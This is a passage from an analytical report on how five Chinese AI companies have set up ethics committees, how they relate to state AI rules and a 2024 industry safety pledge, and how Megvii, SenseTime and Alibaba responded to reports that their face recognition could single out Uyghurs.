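None of the committees is explicitly described as having a veto. SenseTime comes closest, because its second stage would serve little purpose if a product could fail it and still go ahead. Tencent's joint review is meant to ensure that a model meets regulatory requirements before release, which implies that staff can hold back an unlawful one. But a lawful product could still conflict with ARCC, for example by giving people no way to challenge its decisions, and Tencent does not explain who would object then.

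Figures for how many proposals a committee refuses would help, but they would be hard to interpret, because a committee that refuses nothing may be powerless, or product teams may have learned not to bring it bad proposals. The number of products that changed after review would probably be more informative.

### What has changed since 2021

In 2021 MERICS found that few Chinese companies had turned their principles into concrete procedures, and cited Megvii as one of the few with an internal structure for doing so. It also thought companies were often reluctant to adopt safeguards that take time and money.

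The first finding now needs updating because Alibaba set up its committee the following year, and Baidu later set up one too and adopted written Measures. SenseTime has a staged review process, which an outsider has audited, and Tencent has protocols for each stage of a model's development. Megvii, the exception in 2021, now has the least recent evidence.

The 2026 Ethics Review Measures require companies to set up AI ethics committees that review projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Because these committees are no longer voluntary, having one will be weaker evidence of a company's own intentions than it was in 2019. MERICS doubted whether corporate declarations change how companies research and develop AI, and that question is still unresolved.

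### Alibaba Cloud's D-minus

The most systematic outside assessment covers only one of the five companies, Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Alibaba Cloud received a D-, with a score of 0.87 on a scale where an A is 4.0.

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

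| Area | Examples of what the experts considered | Alibaba Cloud | Best grade of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing | F | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, military use | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | How the company identifies and treats risks | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | Strategy and research on extreme risks | F | D+ |
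| Governance and accountability | Company structure, whistleblowing | D- | B |
| Information sharing | Published specifications, incident reports | D | B+ |

Alibaba Cloud did best on current harms, where the evidence includes benchmarks that outsiders can run on its models. The panel found these results stronger than expected. Alibaba Cloud did much worse on risk assessment, where the experts depend more on what a company discloses about its own testing. The weaker result could mean that Alibaba does little risk assessment or that it publishes little of what it does.

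The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Alibaba, meaning a document that sets out which risks the company will test for and how it will respond if it finds them. It also found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel, and urged Alibaba to publish a framework and a whistleblower policy. Alibaba's 2022 ethics committee evidently did not satisfy the reviewers on governance. They credited the company with safety work by both its security team and the team that builds its Qwen models, and with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

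The D- may not reflect Alibaba's ethics work as a whole. Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which measures its position in a public debate more than its care with products. The index also has a separate area for extreme risks, while Alibaba's committee began with questions such as privacy and fairness to small merchants.

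Bias against Chinese companies is a less convincing explanation, because the American company xAI and the French company Mistral scored below Alibaba Cloud, and even Anthropic, which came first, received only a C+.

### Unpublished tests

The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the researchers could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, and only nine of those had results by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

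The companies may have tested many of these models privately. Tencent, for instance, says it attacks its own systems to find weaknesses before others do, and Baidu told EOS about its work on bias four years before publishing its Measures. The count is therefore good evidence that the companies disclose little, but weak evidence that they test little. The totals also combine all nine companies, so they cannot show whether Tencent is more open than Alibaba or Baidu.

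Independent tests can partly avoid this problem. Concordia AI, which published the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report in July, also runs a platform that evaluates the safety of advanced models. In May it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In August it announced that its measures of risk had risen severalfold. Such tests can show whether a model is safe to use, but not whether an ethics committee influenced the result.

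## Do the companies follow the state, advise it or sell to it?

The five companies have done all three. Baidu and Tencent announced AI principles before the state did, and company staff have sat on the official committees that write principles and standards. Since 2023, however, the government has made much of its advice mandatory. Megvii, SenseTime and Alibaba have had to answer for technology that could identify Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whose homeland is Xinjiang in western China.

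### State guidance from 2017 to 2023

The State Council's plan of July 2017 gave companies a direction but no procedure. According to *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, the plan treats AI as both a technical and a social matter and calls for careful management of both sides. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee on AI governance. On 17 June that year the committee issued the 2019 Governance Principles, which DigiChina translated:

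1. **Harmony and friendliness.** AI should serve human well-being, respect human rights and safeguard "societal security".
2. **Fairness and justice.** Developers should eliminate bias and discrimination in data, algorithms and products.
3. **Inclusivity and sharing.** AI should be environmentally friendly, narrow regional gaps and help disadvantaged groups, without data or platform monopolies.
4. **Respect for privacy.** People have a right to know and to choose, and need better ways to withdraw consent.
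5. **Safety, security and controllability.** Systems should become more transparent, explainable and reliable, and in time auditable.
6. **Shared responsibility.** Developers, users and beneficiaries should each have defined responsibilities.
7. **Open collaboration.** Countries should cooperate while respecting each other's approach to governance.
8. **Agile governance.** Governance should adapt as the technology changes, and anticipate risks from more advanced AI.

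The state's principles have much in common with ARCC, which Tencent had issued the year before. Their warning about monopolies is absent from ARCC and was awkward for a company of Tencent's size. Unlike ARCC, the principles offer people no way to challenge a decision.

The same committee published more detailed Ethical Norms in September 2021, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones. They give people the right to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from it at any time and to stop the system. A resident who did not want a face scan at the housing estate's gate would find more support in these norms than in any of the five companies' principles. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) that the norms include no penalties or means of enforcement.

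The central Party and government offices turned to procedure in March 2022, when they issued Opinions on science and technology ethics instructing organisations doing sensitive work in AI to set up ethics committees. Review rules that followed in October 2023 made each institution responsible for reviewing its own work and required outside experts to check high-risk projects, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

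The table sets the companies' main steps against the state's.

| State text | Company steps before the next state text |
|---|---|
| AI plan, July 2017 | Baidu's four principles (May 2018); Tencent's ARCC (2018) |
| 2019 Governance Principles, June 2019 | Megvii's principles (July 2019) and committee (by August 2019); SenseTime's committee (January 2020) and principles (June 2020); Alibaba's governance laboratory (July 2021) |
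| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | — |
| Opinions on science and technology ethics, March 2022 | Alibaba's principles and committee (September 2022) |
| Ethics review rules, October 2023 | Baidu's committee (the same month) and Ethics Measures (August 2024); SenseTime's revised committee charter (2024); Tencent's current principles (2025) |

Only Baidu and Tencent had AI principles before the state did. Megvii published its principles three weeks after the state's 2019 Governance Principles, and SenseTime and Alibaba took longer. Alibaba and Baidu set up ethics committees only after the state had asked for them, so their motive may have been compliance as much as conscience. Megvii and SenseTime had committees about two years before the Opinions, but they also sold the most sensitive technology and had the most to explain to investors.

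### What the 2026 Measures require

Ten government departments released the 2026 Ethics Review Measures in early April. The rules apply to AI research and development that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do such work must form an AI ethics committee. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and be able to work independently. Tencent's AI Technical Committee consists of technical leads, so Tencent would need to broaden it or have another body do the reviews. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre, which the authorities supervise.

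The head of a project applies to the committee with a technical plan, a description of the data, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. In an ordinary review at least five members must meet, and they have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. They consider:

- whether the benefits to people justify the risks
- whether the data and algorithms are fair and free of discrimination
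- whether the system is robust and its users can intervene
- whether the developer discloses its purpose, logic and risks
- whether records make it possible to trace responsibility
- whether privacy protection is adequate

The committee must normally check an approved project again within a year, and it can suspend or end the work. None of the five companies had explicitly said that its own committee could suspend or end a project.

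Three kinds of development also need a second review by outside experts: human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society; and highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health is at stake. A private company applies to its provincial authorities, whose experts examine the committee's opinion and respond within 30 days. The list does not name face recognition, so a police camera system might not need the second review, while a social media algorithm seems to need it.

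A product may also skip the outside review if it already goes through registration or approval that covers ethics, under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or generative AI. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba all have products under those rules, so the new outside review may change less for them than it first appears. The Measures also create no new penalties. According to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, officials must punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress.

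On 9 May 2026 the industry ministry announced a pilot of the system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) named algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI among the reasons. Provinces that host national AI pilot zones were to nominate one or two cities each, and the pilot was to run from 1 June to 30 November. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) lists the targets: at least three expert reviews of high-risk work, more than five new standards and a database of cases. Three reviews would be enough to try out the procedure, but too few to show how strict it is. Places that do well can expect public recognition and preferential funding. In August a vice-minister said that the ministry was organising reviews in multiple cities, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*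 (2026).

### Company people on official committees

Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba had employees on a government advisory committee before the companies had AI ethics principles. The Strategic Advisory Committee began advising on the government's new AI plan in November 2017. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists five members from industry, including Yao Xing, then at Tencent, Wang Haifeng of Baidu and Min Wanli, then at Alibaba. Min said the committee's job was to give the government strategic guidance, especially on developing the AI industry. CSET found press reports of only two events that the whole committee attended, so membership may have provided access to the government more than actual advisory work.

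Megvii was more closely involved in the drafting, since its chief executive, Yin Qi, sat on the expert committee that wrote the 2019 Governance Principles. The company was therefore not only reacting to news from the ministry when it quickly published its own AI criteria that July. By then it had also helped draw up 19 AI standards, according to EqualOcean's *Megvii Publishes "AI Application Criteria", Becoming Industry Rule Maker*. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee, is now on SenseTime's board.

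In March 2019 Robin Li of Baidu, then a member of China's national political advisory body, told its plenary session that discussion of AI ethics in China had only just begun. Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) reports that Li called for government-led research and for leading companies to take more responsibility for applying principles. The 2019 Governance Principles appeared three months later, but the ministry was probably already working on them. Li's proposal also suited Baidu, since a company that leads in applying principles can influence what they mean in practice.

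Standards may matter more than principles because engineers can test a product against them. In late 2024 the industry ministry set up a 41-member committee to write and revise AI standards. Its members include Tencent vice-president Jiang Jie, Ma Yanjun of Baidu, Judy Zhu Hongru of Alibaba's cloud unit and experts from SenseTime (Feng, *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members on new China AI standards committee*). Standards on ethics and risk are part of the committee's founding plan. The companies thus help write the standards, while CAICT, a state body, runs the process as the committee's secretariat.

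### A safety pledge that all five signed

CAICT also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which published a set of voluntary safety commitments on 24 December 2024. All five companies were among the 17 that signed, along with Huawei, DeepSeek and others. The full text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), part of a database of AI policy, has six promises:

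1. Appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, and manage risks from development to deployment.
2. Test models before release, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
3. Protect training data and users' data.
4. Secure the hardware and software that run AI, and prepare for incidents.
5. Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks.
6. Study the risks of new applications, including bias, discrimination and loss of control.

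CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were keeping these promises. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) took this as a sign that CAICT was serious, although the commitments are not binding. The results, published that July, were short summaries of 43 common practices that do not let a reader compare Tencent with Baidu. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) called them "relatively generic" and uninformative about individual companies.

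CAICT and its partners revised the pledge at the same time. Members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks, launched the new version. This version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), adds a promise of international cooperation and more attention to the misuse of advanced AI. None of its seven commitments mentions bias or discrimination, which the sixth used to cover.

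In July 2025 CAICT published safety evaluations of 15 models, including nine from Alibaba's Qwen series. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk. But CAICT anonymises most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Foreign researchers disagree about what the pledge means. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that the pledge closely follows the commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both call for red-teaming, transparency about models and internal safety structures, sometimes in identical words. Singer adds that the Seoul commitments centre on dangerous capabilities and what a company will do if a model reaches them, while the Chinese ones cover data, infrastructure and open-source models more fully.

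Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks the idea of *anquan* is different despite the shared words. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to state standards for generative AI published a few months later. The standards also require red-teaming, with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, but the first risks they list are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. In sample questions from one of the drafting bodies, advocacy of human rights is treated as a possible threat to state power.

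Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 listed some, but added praise for government efforts and a reminder about national unity. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek listed none. The answers fit the standards, but one question per model is a small test.

Singer and Colville partly describe different things. Singer compares what companies promised, and Colville looks at what a model must do before the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, lets the public use it. A developer can test a model both for help with biological weapons and for forbidden opinions about Taiwan. Evidence for both accounts has since grown. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, although the tests it planned for the first half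 of the year covered only part of the new list. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research finding that technical standards for generative AI increasingly contain political requirements.

The five companies' agreement with the Seoul commitments is less certain. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), none of the Chinese companies that signed the commitments had fulfilled them. By contrast, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba must meet the regulator's requirements before they can launch a chatbot.

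### Selling face recognition to the state

The most serious test of the companies' principles began in April 2019, before most of those principles existed. Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times that police in several Chinese cities were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs by their appearance. Police in the central Chinese city of Sanmenxia had run such a screening 500,000 times in a month. Mozur named Megvii and SenseTime among the companies behind the technology. Megvii said it cared about the safety of individuals and did not monitor groups. SenseTime said the relevant teams did not know of any such use.

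That October the US Commerce Department put both companies on its Entity List, which restricts their purchases of American technology, because of human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Megvii said there were no grounds for the decision, and that Xinjiang had provided about 1 percent of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. These figures cover only Xinjiang, but Mozur had described police using the technology elsewhere in China. SenseTime, which had sold its stake in a Xinjiang joint venture that spring, said it was developing a code of ethics. It set up its ethics committee three months after the listing.

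More specific evidence about Megvii came out in December 2020, when IPVM, a US research firm that covers video surveillance, and The Washington Post published a 2018 Huawei test report. Huawei had tested Megvii's software on its own equipment and recorded that a "Uyghur alarm" had passed. Megvii said that its products were not designed to target or label ethnic groups. Huawei said that the test had not led to real use. The report is good evidence that the function existed, but it does not show a sale.

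A week later, IPVM and The New York Times reported that Alibaba's cloud unit had shown customers how to detect Uyghur faces in images and videos. Alibaba gave the frankest reply of the three, saying that it was dismayed, that the feature was a trial no customer had used, and that it had removed ethnic labels from its products. It also said it would not allow its technology to target ethnic groups. Alibaba had no published AI principles at the time, and its own staff had either missed the problem or accepted it before outsiders found it.

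IPVM then found patent applications from SenseTime and Megvii that mentioned identifying Uyghurs or classifying people by ethnicity. SenseTime called the reference regrettable and promised to revise it, while Megvii said it would withdraw its application. A patent application does not prove that a product exists, but this was the second document in two months that was hard to reconcile with Megvii's denial. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in either company. It cited SenseTime's work on identifying Uyghurs, and SenseTime called the accusations unfounded. SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong share sale but completed it later that month.

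None of these cases involves Tencent. In January 2025, however, the US Defense Department put Tencent on a list of companies it says work with China's military. Tencent called this a mistake.

Megvii fell furthest short of its own promises. It had pledged not to weaponize its technology, and Dai reported that in its listing application Yin spoke of solutions that "respect people's dignity and privacy". An alarm that goes off because a passer-by looks Uyghur violates both. The Huawei test took place about 18 months before Megvii published its principles, so it did not break them, but Megvii did not publicly explain who had asked for the function or whether its ethics committee had looked into it. Under SenseTime's principles, developers should consider human rights before they apply AI, and the company had an ethics committee when IPVM found the patent application. SenseTime responded about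 the application's wording but did not say whether anyone had reviewed the idea. Alibaba removed the feature and ruled out any repeat, which is what a promise of fairness should lead to, but the headings of the principles it published in 2022 do not include that rule.

### Partners in making rules, or working within limits?

MERICS sees the companies as helping to make the rules, and good evidence supports this. Tencent wrote about AI safety with CAICT in 2017, and Yin helped to draft the state's first set of principles. Singer adds that in 2019 and 2020 AIIA working groups produced recommendations and an industry pledge, which became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. However, CAICT officials led those groups, so their work is better evidence of cooperation than of companies getting the rules they wanted.

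The other reading is that companies can discuss ethics freely only where the Party has no fixed position. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* points to the 2023 generative AI rules, which require developers to uphold core socialist values and prevent content that endangers national unity or damages the country's image. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, in its notes on a draft of the 2026 Measures, interprets the reviews as intended to protect both human life and the "Communist Party-led social order". An ethics committee at Tencent or Baidu could assess how well a model avoids forbidden content, but it could hardly decide that the prohibition was unethical.

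The first reading fits questions such as how to test a model, label its output or trace a fault, where officials need the companies' expertise. The second explains politics and policing better. When Megvii, SenseTime and Alibaba responded to the reports about Uyghurs, they denied the use, regretted the wording or withdrew the feature, but none criticised the police for wanting the technology.
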